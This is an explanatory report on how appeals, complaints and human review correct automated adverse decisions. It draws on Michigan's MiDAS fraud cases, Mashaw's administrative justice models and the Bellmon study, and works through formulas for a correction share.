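# Measuring whether appeals, complaints and human review correct AI decisions

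## Appeals, complaints and human review of automated decisions

Public agencies and companies use software to decide, or to help their staff decide, who receives a benefit, which insurance claims to pay and which posts to take down. An adverse decision refuses, removes or penalises something, as when an insurer denies a claim or an agency issues a fine. Organisations that make such decisions usually offer some way to contest them. A correction channel is any route for checking and changing a decision: human review, internal reconsideration by the same organisation, appeal to an independent body, or complaint. Judging a channel requires knowing how many of the wrong decisions it finds and what then happens to the people affected. Both depend on more than the quality of the final hearing, because an error can go uncorrected at any of seven stages: the human check before a decision goes out,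 notice, challenge, review, reversal, repair, and change to the system that produced the error.

### One decision, stage by stage

Grant Bauserman drew unemployment benefits in Michigan from September 2013 to March 2014. On 3 December 2014 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency issued two notices finding that he had been ineligible for the money and had deliberately misled the agency to get it. The agency said he owed $19,910, including penalties and interest. It withdrew both findings almost ten months later. In his lawsuit, Bauserman attributed the findings to MiDAS, the agency's automated fraud-detection system. The dates come from the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022).

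MiDAS could take a case from first suspicion to final notice without a human check. As the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the software looked for mismatches between employers' wage reports and claimants' eligibility, sent the claimant a questionnaire, and recorded a missing reply as deliberate fraud. Claimants had 10 days to answer electronically or 14 on paper. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant indicated that she had not meant to give false information. MiDAS could not judge intent. Staff could make the determination instead, but they applied the same logic trees (fixed chains of if-then rules), so their decisions were not necessarily independent of the software's logic. A consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to have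 an examiner review each recommended decision, but an examiner who disagreed with the software would still have needed a manager's approval.

The agency then gave claimants poor notice. MiDAS generated three documents for a default fraud finding, two of which had the same title and form number but different contents. The first gave a reason for the overpayment but not for the conclusion that the claimant had acted on purpose. The agency sent its communications to Teddy Broe, who sued alongside Bauserman, through an online account that he had stopped opening once his benefits ended.

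Claimants then had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. The notices did not mention that claimants could appeal late for good cause. If a claimant did not appeal, MiDAS sent a demand letter and then intercepted tax refunds, after which the agency could garnish wages. Bauserman protested on time through the agency's website. Broe wrote in April 2015, nine months after the decision against him, and the agency at first refused his appeal as late.

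Bauserman's protest reached the Michigan Administrative Hearing System, the state's hearing office, which sent it back to the agency. On 16 June 2015, while the protest was still open, the agency intercepted his tax refund. On 30 September, after reviewing what he had submitted, the agency declared the December findings "null and void". It is hard to say how much his protest contributed to this reversal, because the agency had stopped making automated fraud findings the month before.

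By the time the agency paid back what it had taken, Bauserman had started a class action. The case ran for seven years until the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement. Only people the agency first took money from on or after 9 March 2015 could qualify. That limit followed from a 2019 ruling on filing deadlines, under which a third named plaintiff, Karl Williams, had sued too late.

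The last stage is changing the system. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency committed to practices it had adopted since August 2015. Trained staff review every potential fraud case, and the agency sends findings by post as well as email and delays collection while an appeal is pending. Bauserman would have kept his refund in June 2015 under the rule on collection. Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

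### Four kinds of correction channel

The channels differ in who controls them and in what they can order.

| Channel | Who runs it | Who can start it | Can it bind the decision-maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | The organisation that decides | Usually the organisation, as a routine step; sometimes the person affected, on request | Only if the reviewer has authority to change the output |
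| Internal reconsideration | The same organisation, preferably through different staff | The person affected | Yes, since the organisation replaces its own decision |
| Appeal to an independent body | A tribunal, hearing office or court | A person with legal standing, normally within a deadline | Yes, within the limits of the body's powers |
| Complaint | The organisation's complaints office, or an ombudsman | A person affected; some ombudsmen can also open an inquiry themselves | Usually not; most ombudsmen recommend |

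Review bodies differ in what they can correct. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) uses Australian administrative law as a model for contesting algorithmic decisions. In that system, internal review is usually the first step. A tribunal conducting a "merits review" re-examines the facts, law and policy and can make a fresh decision, but it may hear only the kinds of case that legislation assigns to it. A court conducting a "judicial review" decides whether the decision-making process was lawful. If it was not, the court can send the matter back to the original decision-maker, so a person can win in court and still receive the same decision. An ombudsman can investigate a fault that affects thousands of files but can't be detected from any one of them.

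The main weakness of human review is that reviewers may lack the authority or confidence to override the system. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear its recommendation will prove correct or feel unqualified to dispute it. The EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

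Cases also move between channels, which makes outcomes harder to count. Bauserman's case began as an appeal and ended as an internal reconsideration, so a hearing office that counted only its own rulings would report no reversal for him.

### Why the records of mass adjudication matter

There are few published records of what happens when people contest decisions by modern machine-learning systems. The best substitute is evidence from mass adjudication, in which an agency or company decides very large numbers of individual cases under common rules. Benefit offices, veterans' agencies and health insurers all do this, with and without automation. They date and file each decision and record what happened to it afterwards. Because the same rules apply to every case, an error in one is likely to recur in others. Agencies occasionally review decisions that nobody contested, and these reviews are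 the most informative because they can find errors that never appear in appeal statistics.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports on a review of fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases. Staff re-examined another 62,784 in which the person had never appealed. They reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that it had started and then referred to an investigator. They made roughly 44,000 reversals in total, about nine for every case resolved on appeal, whatever the outcome of the appeal.

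In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so the review overturned the accusation and often left the overpayment standing. An earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributed 72% of 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement to averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. This method, which the U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed, made it look as if people had worked in weeks when they had not. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not, so some reversals reflect missing evidence and do not establish that the claimant was innocent. Converting the 85% into an error rate therefore requires a stated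 reference standard, meaning the judgment against which a decision counts as right or wrong.

The gap between 85% and 44% is weak evidence of how much investigators added, because the cases referred to them may have differed from the rest to begin with.

This evidence may carry over only partly to AI. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Its mistakes came from written rules, so a reviewer who understood the wage-averaging rule could find thousands of them at once. A trained model's mistakes may be scattered in ways that no such rule would expose. The evidence on the later stages probably carries over better, because whether a claimant opens a letter, understands it and replies within 30 days has little to do with the kind of software that produced the letter.

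### What the law requires

Several legal systems now oblige organisations to provide a correction channel. In the EU, Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions and to obtain human intervention, as Lyons and colleagues note. The EU's AI Act covers systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 86 entitles a person affected by certain decisions to an explanation of the system's role in them. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

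In the United States, the oldest duty comes from the Constitution. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations from a workshop on government AI, says that due process entitles people to understandable notice and an opportunity to object across a wide range of government decisions. Federal agencies must also follow a memorandum on AI from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that directs how agencies are run. According to the National Law Review, the current memorandum requires agencies to offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions and to build in safeguards for human intervention. Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, along with their risk determinations and waivers.

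Agencies must offer appeals only for "high-impact" uses, broadly those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Whether the duty applies therefore depends largely on how an agency classifies its own systems. When the compliance deadline arrived, FedScoop, a news outlet on government technology, found that some agencies had met the requirements, others had reclassified their uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. FedScoop reported that the Department of Health and Human Services had placed only two of nearly 450 uses in the category that requires heightened risk management, but it could not tell from the published entries whether the department had misclassified any.

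These provisions mostly require that people have a way to challenge decisions. They give a person the right to object, to reach a human being or to receive an explanation, but they set no minimum for how many wrong decisions must be found. Some sectoral rules, including the EU's Digital Services Act for online platforms and certain disclosure rules for health insurers, also require organisations to publish the results of challenges.

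American litigation over MiDAS also focused on procedure. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the two agency supervisors whom the four remaining plaintiffs had sued. By then the suit covered only claims in which the state had offered several procedural protections before ending any benefits, and the plaintiffs had not shown that those procedures violated clearly established law.

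### Measures of form and measures of outcome

An organisation that wants to show compliance will naturally use measures of form, which track what the law requires: whether notices mention the right to appeal, whether staff answer within the deadline, and whether a trained person signs off each case. Measures of outcome track what happened to decisions, such as the share of contested decisions that reviewers changed (the reversal rate) or the share of all wrong adverse decisions that were reversed and put right (the correction share, whose formula comes later). The EDPS defines effective human oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful results. Its document offers no legal interpretation, so the definition is not binding.

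Research on explainable AI, the field that tries to make a system's outputs intelligible to people, has mostly worked on form. The most developed example comes from Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, who propose a Contestability Assessment Score between 0 and 1. The organisation fills in a questionnaire about eight properties of its system. It divides the points for each property by the maximum available, multiplies by a weight, and adds up the results:

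CAS = Σ (weight × points ÷ maximum points), where the weights sum to 1.

The main worked example is a hospital system that reads chest X-rays. Patients have no formal appeal process, nobody proactively tells them about a right to contest, and only clinicians can raise a challenge.

| Property | Weight | Points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
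| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.551 |

So a system that patients cannot challenge scores above the midpoint. Moreira and colleagues then recommend a package of highly feasible improvements, including a formal appeal process and information for patients about their rights. The package raises the score to 0.622. Of that gain, 0.050 comes from better use of feedback and only 0.021 from easier contestation. (Their second example, a bank's loan system, needs recalculating before anyone relies on it: the listed contributions add up to 0.513, and the paper gives 0.44.)

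The results of challenges affect the score in only one place. An organisation earns one point out of ten under "ease of contestation", worth 0.007 of the total, if users can see statistics on past appeals. It would earn that point whether the statistics showed that every challenge had failed or that most had succeeded. Moreira and colleagues' formal definition of contestability includes the success rate of the group of users that fares worst, and their criteria require that a challenge be capable of changing the decision. But their questionnaire leaves the success rate out. Even if the questionnaire included it, the score would describe only the people who challenged. MiDAS would get full marks for openness to contestation because any claimant could appeal, and the 62,784 findings that nobody appealed would not affect its score.

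A design checklist is still useful, chiefly before a system goes live, when there are no outcomes to count. A checklist that asked whether claimants would see and understand the notices could have caught several of Michigan's failures in advance. The Lawfare recommendations go further than a checklist by calling for agencies to stress-test the procedure for contesting decisions on real-world examples before deployment. If testers include known errors in such a trial, the agency can count how many the procedure corrects.

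## What counts as a correct decision

Many of the people whom Michigan's reviewers cleared of fraud had still received money they were not owed. Whether such a case counts as a corrected error depends on what the original decision was for. Much of the academic work on this problem, in a field called administrative justice, starts from *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983). The Yale law professor Jerry Mashaw wrote it after studying how the US Social Security Administration (SSA) handles claims for disability benefits.

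Officials made those decisions by hand. A state agency decided from documents whether a claimant was disabled, and reviewed its decision if the claimant objected. A claimant who lost twice could have a hearing before an administrative law judge, who worked for the SSA but decided cases independently. The claimant could then appeal to the SSA's Appeals Council, and after that to a federal court.

### Mashaw's three models

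Critics of the disability programme disagreed about what was wrong with it, and Mashaw concluded that they were holding it to three competing ideals. He took a process to be just if its qualities give people reasons to accept its decisions, and each ideal supplies a different reason (Halliday and Scott, *A Cultural Analysis of Administrative Justice*). Michael Adler, a British scholar, later extended the scheme and matched each ideal with a typical remedy (Arvind, Halliday and Stirton, 2024, *Thought Styles on Administrative Justice Systems*).

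Under *bureaucratic rationality*, legislators have already decided who deserves a benefit, and officials should carry out that choice accurately, consistently and cheaply. A good decision applies the rule to the true facts. Personal discretion threatens consistency, so officials work from detailed guidance. The typical remedy is a review inside the agency. The natural measure is the error rate, counting both wrong grants and wrong denials, weighed against the cost of deciding.

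The *professional treatment* model is based on medicine. It aims to match available resources to the claimant's needs, and a good decision is a sound clinical judgment within a continuing relationship. Because the professional revises that judgment as the patient's condition changes, there may be no single moment at which it is right or wrong. A dissatisfied claimant seeks a second opinion or complains to a professional body. A supporter of this model would measure whether needs were met.

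*Moral judgment* comes from the courtroom. The decision-maker has to establish facts and also judge what the claimant deserves, which involves questions of reasonableness and responsibility that cannot be answered from a file. A decision is good if the claimant first had a full and equal opportunity to make a case. The typical remedy is an appeal to a court or tribunal, and the measure is whether people got a fair hearing.

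Mashaw found all three attractive but thought that each tends to displace the others in practice. Rules strict enough to make a thousand officials decide consistently leave a doctor little room for judgment. He favored bureaucratic rationality, with some qualifications.

### One claim under three models

*How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) describes the "perennial marginal case": a 55-year-old semi-skilled man with high blood pressure and chronic lower back trouble. Under the law, his claim depended on whether he could still do any substantial work that existed in the national economy. According to the Social Security Administration's *The Bellmon Report* (1982), officials first checked whether he was working, whether his impairment was severe, and whether it matched or equalled an entry in an official list of disabling conditions. If it did not, they assessed what he could still physically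 do and whether that was enough for his old job. If it wasn't, they consulted tables that combined his remaining capacity with his age, education and experience.

Suppose the claim depends on how much the claimant can lift, and he can lift just enough to be refused under a strict reading of the rules.

| What happens | Bureaucratic rationality | Professional treatment | Moral judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
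| The agency refuses him on paper and he gives up | Correct and cheap | Poor: nobody has dealt with his back or his prospects of work | Poor: he never met anyone who decided his claim |
| A judge refuses him after a full hearing | Correct but expensive | Poor, for the same reason | Good |
| A judge grants the benefit after a full hearing | An error | Good, if money is what he needs | Good |

A hearing office that counts reversals would record the last row as a correction, but an accuracy auditor would record it as a false reversal, meaning the reversal of a decision that was right by the reference standard.

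Mashaw's article also gives a reason for not worrying much about this man. Disability is a continuum, and only the decision is yes or no. Let N(s) be the social value of paying a claimant with severity s, minus the social cost, which includes lost work and taxpayers' resentment. N rises with severity, and the legal threshold should lie where N = 0. The two ways of adding up mistakes are then:

Error rate = wrong decisions ÷ all decisions

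Cost of error = Σ |N(s)| over the wrong decisions

Refusing benefits to someone who is gravely disabled does great harm, while a mistake in either direction about someone near the threshold does little. Both count equally in the error rate. Mashaw argued that most cases reaching a hearing are close, so either outcome in them can count as "accurate", and that hearings mainly serve to make the result legitimate.

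Nobody can observe N, so one shortcut is to price an error at the value of the claim. In Mashaw's figures, an average claim was worth about $30,000 and cost less than $500 to decide, so one percentage point of extra accuracy would justify spending 60% more on administration. Mashaw distrusted this calculation because a benefit transfers money from some people to others, and society gains only if the money does more good for those who receive it. A cruder approach is still usable, which is to record clear errors separately from arguable ones. The SSA's quality reviewers already worked roughly like this, noting only relatively clear errors.

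### Adler's additions and the critics

Adler thought the three models missed changes in public services since the 1980s, so he added three more. In the *managerial* model, managers are accountable for meeting published performance targets, and the remedy is publicity. In the *consumerist* model, the agency tries to satisfy its users, who can complain or claim compensation. In the *market* model, unhappy customers switch providers or sue. Much of what organisations now report about themselves, such as processing times and satisfaction scores, fits these models. Switching is of limited use in the public sector, since a claimant can't take a disability claim to a rival agency.

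Critics reply that most of this has little to do with how anyone decides a case. A hospital may survey its patients and compete for them without changing how its doctors diagnose. Arvind and colleagues concede that Adler's list adds only one new way of making a front-line decision, a kind of bargain in which the official asks what the claimant wants. But they defend him because he was describing whole systems, including redress, and because a claimant experiences the first decision and the appeal as parts of a single claim. They also point out that a system's designers and its users may disagree about what makes an outcome acceptable. For example, proof that the agency is 95% accurate may not satisfy a claimant who wants a hearing.

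Halliday and Scott call Mashaw's original list of three models lopsided. They also see no reason to expect it to be complete, because he drew it from what critics of one American programme were saying at the time. Kagan (2006), in *The Organization of Administrative Justice Systems*, sorts systems by how formal their rules are and how much say the affected person has. This produces three types similar to Mashaw's models and a fourth, negotiation or mediation, in which the rules are informal and the affected person has a large say.

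Margaret Doyle and Nick O'Brien make a more political objection. They argue that Mashaw and Adler both imagine a lone claimant dealing with an official, and so lose sight of equality and of shared problems. Paul Daly, a scholar of administrative law, answers in *In Defence of Mashaw's Administrative Justice Models* (2019) that Mashaw was interpreting existing institutions, whereas Doyle and O'Brien are proposing better ones. He adds that the models don't stop an agency from investigating the causes of its mistakes, and he thinks reformers need some framework to start from.

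Daly is more useful on where the models apply. In *Thinking about Administrative Justice* (2019) he adopts a distinction from Buck, Kirkham and Thompson between getting it right (the first decision), putting it right (redress for the individual) and setting it right (changes that improve later decisions). He finds Mashaw's models hard to improve on for first decisions but weak on the other two. In his later defence he credits Mashaw with covering redress as well, so his view on redress is not quite settled. He consistently holds that the models don't address setting it right. An organisation can therefore satisfy any of Mashaw's three ideals in its individual cases and still keep repeating the same mistake.

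### Can appeals control systematic error?

Mashaw doubted that individual appeals could do much about errors that recur across a caseload. In 1978, he and several colleagues had studied the disability hearings and concluded that court review cost more than it was worth as a way of correcting decisions or disciplining the agency. Gelbach and Marcus (2018), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, tested that conclusion against newer figures. Federal courts send back only 2–3% of the hearing judges' denials, or about six cases a year for a judge who decides around 540. Only claimants can appeal to the courts, and they choose which cases to bring, so the courts see a skewed selection and never see a wrongful grant.

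Feedback from the courts to Social Security Administration (SSA) judges is also weak. Judges in one office that had many cases sent back told Gelbach and Marcus that the courts did not understand their work, and the office had no routine for learning from the rulings. The SSA told its judges to ignore a new appeals-court precedent until headquarters announced that it conflicted with agency policy. Headquarters made just over eighty such announcements in thirty years.

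In the 2015 fiscal year the SSA paid $38.1 million in legal fees to claimants who had won in court. That money could instead have paid about 240 more judges, an increase of 18%. Court review corrected at most six and a half errors per judge that year, so hiring would have been the better investment if lighter caseloads had led each judge to make seven fewer mistakes. The calculation assumes an effect of lighter caseloads on accuracy that Gelbach and Marcus do not measure.

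Mashaw preferred quality assurance, in which the agency examines a sample of its decisions, and expected it to help most before the hearing stage, when many cases are clear-cut. Kagan lists sampling audits separately from appeals because they can reveal patterns and officials whose decisions differ from their colleagues'. But neither appeals nor sample reviews are obviously sufficient alone. Ames and Handan-Nader, writing after a quality-review pilot at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, call for both outside intervention and internal management. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that automation disables some of the protections of an adversarial hearing, so inspecting the system has to provide part of that protection.

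Defenders of appeals have two replies. One accepts accuracy as the goal but says Mashaw overlooked a way to reach it. Gelbach and Marcus show that federal judges who see many cases from one agency can spot a persistent problem, such as a biased immigration judge or a guidance document that distorts denials, and press the agency to fix it. This seems right, but it only works for problems that enough people bring to court.

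The other reply is that claimants deserve a hearing whether or not it makes decisions more accurate. Greenberg, a serving disability judge, accused Mashaw of abandoning due process for administrative tidiness in a fierce review of his book (*Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice*, 1984). Greenberg wanted the official who had denied a claim to defend the denial at a hearing, with published precedents binding the judges. On this view, an agency that decides accurately but never listens to people still wrongs them. This is a strong argument for keeping appeals, but it gives no reason to think that they find most errors. An organisation that relies on it should not present its appeals process as a safeguard of accuracy.

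### How far adjudicators disagree

All of this assumes that someone can tell which decisions were wrong. The Bellmon report is still an unusually direct test of that assumption. Congress ordered the review because it was concerned that judges were overturning so many state denials. The SSA took 3,600 recent decisions by its judges and had two of its units decide each case again without knowing the judge's or the other unit's decision. The judges had allowed 64% of the claims. The Appeals Council, applying the same standards as the judges, allowed 48%. The Office of Assessment, applying the standards that state agencies had to follow, allowed 13%.

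The gap between 64% and 48% understates the disagreement, because some differences cancelled out. The Council would have denied 37% of the claims that the judges allowed and allowed 21% of those they denied. Together that makes about 31% of all cases. Two bodies that allowed 64% and 48% of claims at random would agree 49.4% of the time, and these two agreed 68.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then:

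κ = (0.688 − 0.494) ÷ (1 − 0.494) ≈ 0.38

where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Even when the Council and the judges reached the same result, they agreed on the reason much less often.

Some of the gap arose because the judges had met the claimants, while the reviewers had only the files. In a separate subsample, the SSA removed everything connected with the claimant's in-person appearance and gave the files to other judges, and the allowance rate fell from more than 60% to 46%. When it also removed the evidence added since the state agency's last decision, the rate fell to 31%. So about half of the allowances seem to have depended on information the state agency never saw. The rest did not, so much of the gap seems to come from differences in standards and judgment.

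These cases were contested and presumably closer than the average claim, so a sample of all decisions would probably show more agreement. But disagreement among judges has persisted. Greenberg cited 1981 figures in which individual judges' award rates ranged from 10% to 90%. In *Reviewing Administrative Review*, David Hausman analysed nearly four million decisions by disability judges and the Appeals Council from 2010 to 2014 and found that the outcome depended more on which judge heard the case than on its strength. The SSA assigns judges at random, so the harsher judges were not simply getting weaker claims. The Appeals Council did not resolve these differences, since on average it failed to distinguish harsher judges' decisions from those of more generous ones.

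### Choosing a reference standard

The Bellmon figures depend heavily on whose judgment is used as the reference standard. In the table, each body in turn is treated as correct on the same 3,600 cases, which had reached a judge because a claimant was contesting the agency's decision.

| Whose judgment is the standard | Share of claims that should have succeeded | Share of the judges' allowances that were wrong |
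|---|---|---|
| The judges | 64% | None, by definition |
| The Appeals Council | 48% | 37% |
| Reviewers using state-agency standards | 13% | At least 80% |

The last figure is a minimum because those reviewers allowed 13 claims in every 100, so they could have agreed with at most 13 of the judges' 64 allowances. Depending on the row, the hearings were either giving benefits to many disabled people who had been wrongly denied them or awarding benefits in error.

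Random mistakes by reviewers cause trouble even when everyone accepts the standard. If a share e of decisions is wrong and a reviewer misjudges a share r of cases in either direction, the reviewer will disagree with

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r

of the decisions. With a true error rate of 5% and a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, that comes to 14%, and about two-thirds of the apparent errors are the reviewer's own. A second independent reviewer helps, and so does publishing how often the two agree. Cases on which competent reviewers split are better reported as a separate group than forced into "right" or "wrong".

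The evaluator also has to decide what evidence reviewers may see. Reviewers who see only the original file test whether the official or the software properly used the evidence available. Those who also see later evidence test whether the person got what he or she was due. The 55-year-old's first denial could be correct by the first test and wrong by the second because his doctor's best report arrived late. The correction share concerns people left with wrong outcomes, so fuller evidence suits it better, provided the evaluator doesn't blame the first decision-maker for not considering evidence that nobody had supplied.

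These choices affect more than the statistics. After the Bellmon study, the SSA announced that it would hold decision-makers at every level to one set of standards, based on those of the state agencies. It also began reviewing allowances by the judges who allowed the most. Its reason, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recorded in *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), was that claimants could appeal a wrongful denial, while a wrongful allowance would otherwise go uncorrected. A review confined to allowances cannot find wrongful denials. Mashaw had warned in 1980 that concentrating on awards would push officials towards refusal, and that only evidence that wrongful awards were more common or more costly could justify this. Some regional checks had found 20% more errors in state agencies' denials than in their awards.

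The SSA later switched to random samples of allowances. *Results of Required Reviews of Administrative Law Judge Decisions*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that these reviews still did not measure the judges' overall accuracy. It also reported that federal courts had upheld only 12 of the 136 Appeals Council reversals appealed to them. Those 136 were probably among the weakest, since somebody thought them worth taking to court. Even so, the Council's judgment had been the standard for assessing the judges, and the courts rarely upheld it in these cases. A random audit of all decisions, granted and refused, avoids the one-sided sample, but the auditors still have to choose a standard of correctness.

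### Perceived fairness

Because of these difficulties, an organisation might prefer to ask people whether they felt fairly treated. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) note that two earlier experiments found no significant difference in perceived fairness between fully automated decisions and ones that a human supervised, and that a third found a benefit only under some conditions.

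Yurrita and colleagues studied a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who let out their homes, then showed each of 223 online participants one of eight versions of a scenario. In half of the versions, AI alone decided whether to send the owner a warning letter. In the others, AI flagged a property and a civil servant decided. Participants rated the human-and-AI arrangement as more able and more benevolent, and adding the human raised perceived fairness by about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. Perceived ability and integrity mediated the effect on fairness. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that they found a difference where earlier studies had not because their civil servant decided every case, whereas the humans in those studies mostly monitored the machine.

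Average perceived benevolence was below the midpoint even with the human. On a scale from −3 to +3, it was −0.49 with the human and −1.68 without. People who agreed with the city's rental policy gave slightly higher ratings for integrity, so a rating of the process partly reflects what someone thinks of the rule. Because participants were rating scenarios, their ratings could not depend on whether the civil servant caught any wrong flags. A reviewer who approved everything the software produced could have received the same ratings, as long as participants believed that the review was real.

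Real appeals can also produce satisfaction without accuracy. Greenberg thought this explained why Congress had tolerated the judges' high reversal rates for so long. Taxpayers wanted strict rules and rejected claimants were angry voters, so the programme kept the strict rules and paid a large proportion of those who appealed. Less determined claimants accepted their denials, which kept costs down. "Program consistency suffered, but everyone went home happy," he wrote. This is one judge's reading of the politics, and he offered no survey to support it. But such a system would do well in any poll of people who had appealed, and the poll would miss everyone who was wrongly refused and did not appeal.

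## How to calculate the share of wrong decisions that are corrected

Reversal rates, like polls, leave out people who were wrongly refused and never appealed, and the choice of denominator can change the rate greatly. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the Social Security Administration must hold a hearing before it stops someone's disability benefits. The two sides disagreed about how often the existing process went wrong. Officials had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that people appealed after losing an internal reconsideration. They had reversed 12.2% of all denials, contested or not, or 3.3% excluding reversals at the reconsideration stage.

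The Court described the 12.2% as the overall rate of error for all denials. That would be true only if people had contested every wrong denial, reviewers had reversed all of them, and no reversal had been a mistake. The Court treated the figures cautiously because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage and 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved a fresh medical examination. It held that the agency did not need to offer a hearing before ending benefits. None of the three percentages measures how many of the people who wrongly lost their benefits got them back.

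### The correction share as a product

Take all the adverse decisions from some period that are wrong by the chosen reference standard. To correct one of them, somebody has to bring it to a reviewer, the reviewer has to reverse it, and the organisation has to carry out the reversal. So:

Correction share = c_w × p × k

- c_w = wrong decisions challenged and reviewed ÷ all wrong decisions
- p = wrong decisions reversed ÷ wrong decisions challenged and reviewed
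- k = reversals carried out ÷ wrong decisions reversed

The middle quantities cancel, leaving wrong decisions corrected ÷ all wrong decisions. Each share must be calculated only from the wrong decisions that got through the previous step. An agency can't use its published reversal rate as p, because that rate also includes correct decisions that people contested.

A challenge that never reaches a reviewer does not count towards c_w. Teddy Broe's appeal in Michigan, for example, would not have counted while the agency was refusing it as late. If an organisation's own staff check every output, c_w is 1, and the correction share equals the catch rate, provided their changes take effect. Evaluators need to decide beforehand how to count partial reversals. If an agency withdraws a fraud finding but keeps the overpayment finding, as in Michigan, the decision is fully corrected only if the overpayment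 finding was right.

The last term, k, is easy to forget. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which classifies the ways that challenges to algorithmic decisions fail, gives the example of a bureau that acknowledges an error but does not update the record. The paper's other types of failure also fit the formula. For example, c_w is zero when a platform removes a post and offers no appeal, and p may take almost any value when reviewers work without clear standards.

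Because the shares multiply, improving the smallest one usually raises the correction share most. If people challenge 10% of wrong decisions and reviewers reverse 90% of those, reversing all of them would raise the correction share from 9% to 10%, while doubling the challenge rate would raise it to 18%.

Many organisations have a second level of appeal, which can correct wrong decisions that the first level left uncorrected. If the first level corrects 54% of wrong decisions and the second corrects 20% of the rest, together they correct 1 − (0.46 × 0.80), or 63.2%, of wrong decisions.

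### Why the reversal rate does not reveal it

The reversal rate mixes wrong decisions with right ones. Let e be the share of adverse decisions that are wrong, c_r the share of right decisions that people challenge, and q the probability that a reviewer reverses a right decision. Then:

Reversal rate = [e·c_w·p + (1 − e)·c_r·q] ÷ [e·c_w + (1 − e)·c_r]

The denominator counts all decisions that reach a reviewer, and the numerator counts those the reviewer reverses. If s is the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, the formula simplifies to s·p + (1 − s)·q. The two challenge rates affect the result only through s, so multiplying both by six doesn't change it.

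Suppose an organisation makes 100,000 adverse decisions, of which 10,000 are wrong. Its reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong decisions they see and 30% of the right ones. The three systems below differ only in which decisions reach the reviewers, and all three carry out every reversal.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions reviewed | 1,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Right decisions reviewed | 200 | 1,200 | 24,000 |
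| Wrong decisions reversed | 900 | 5,400 | 7,200 |
| Right decisions reversed | 60 | 360 | 7,200 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% | 45% |
| Correction share | 9% | 54% | 72% |

A and B have the same reversal rate, but B corrects six times as many errors. C has the lowest reversal rate but corrects the most errors. If any of them failed to carry out one in ten reversals, its correction share would fall by a tenth. B's, for example, would fall from 54% to 48.6%.

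Publishing the number of challenges as well would distinguish A from B here, but only because the example fixes the number of wrong decisions. System A's public record would show 1,200 challenges and 960 reversals out of 100,000 decisions. If 10,000 decisions were wrong, the correction share is 9%. If only 1,000 were wrong and everyone affected by them appealed, the share is 90%, but the public record is the same. The organisation has only two counts from which to work out five unknowns (e, c_w, c_r, p and q).

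Trends in the reversal rate are no more reliable. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by authors at Meta, points out that a platform can reduce its count of reversals by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrongful removals.

Medical researchers call a related problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical cancer screening programme with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients in each group are typical of that group, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have cancer,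 so the scan detects only about 57% of cancers.

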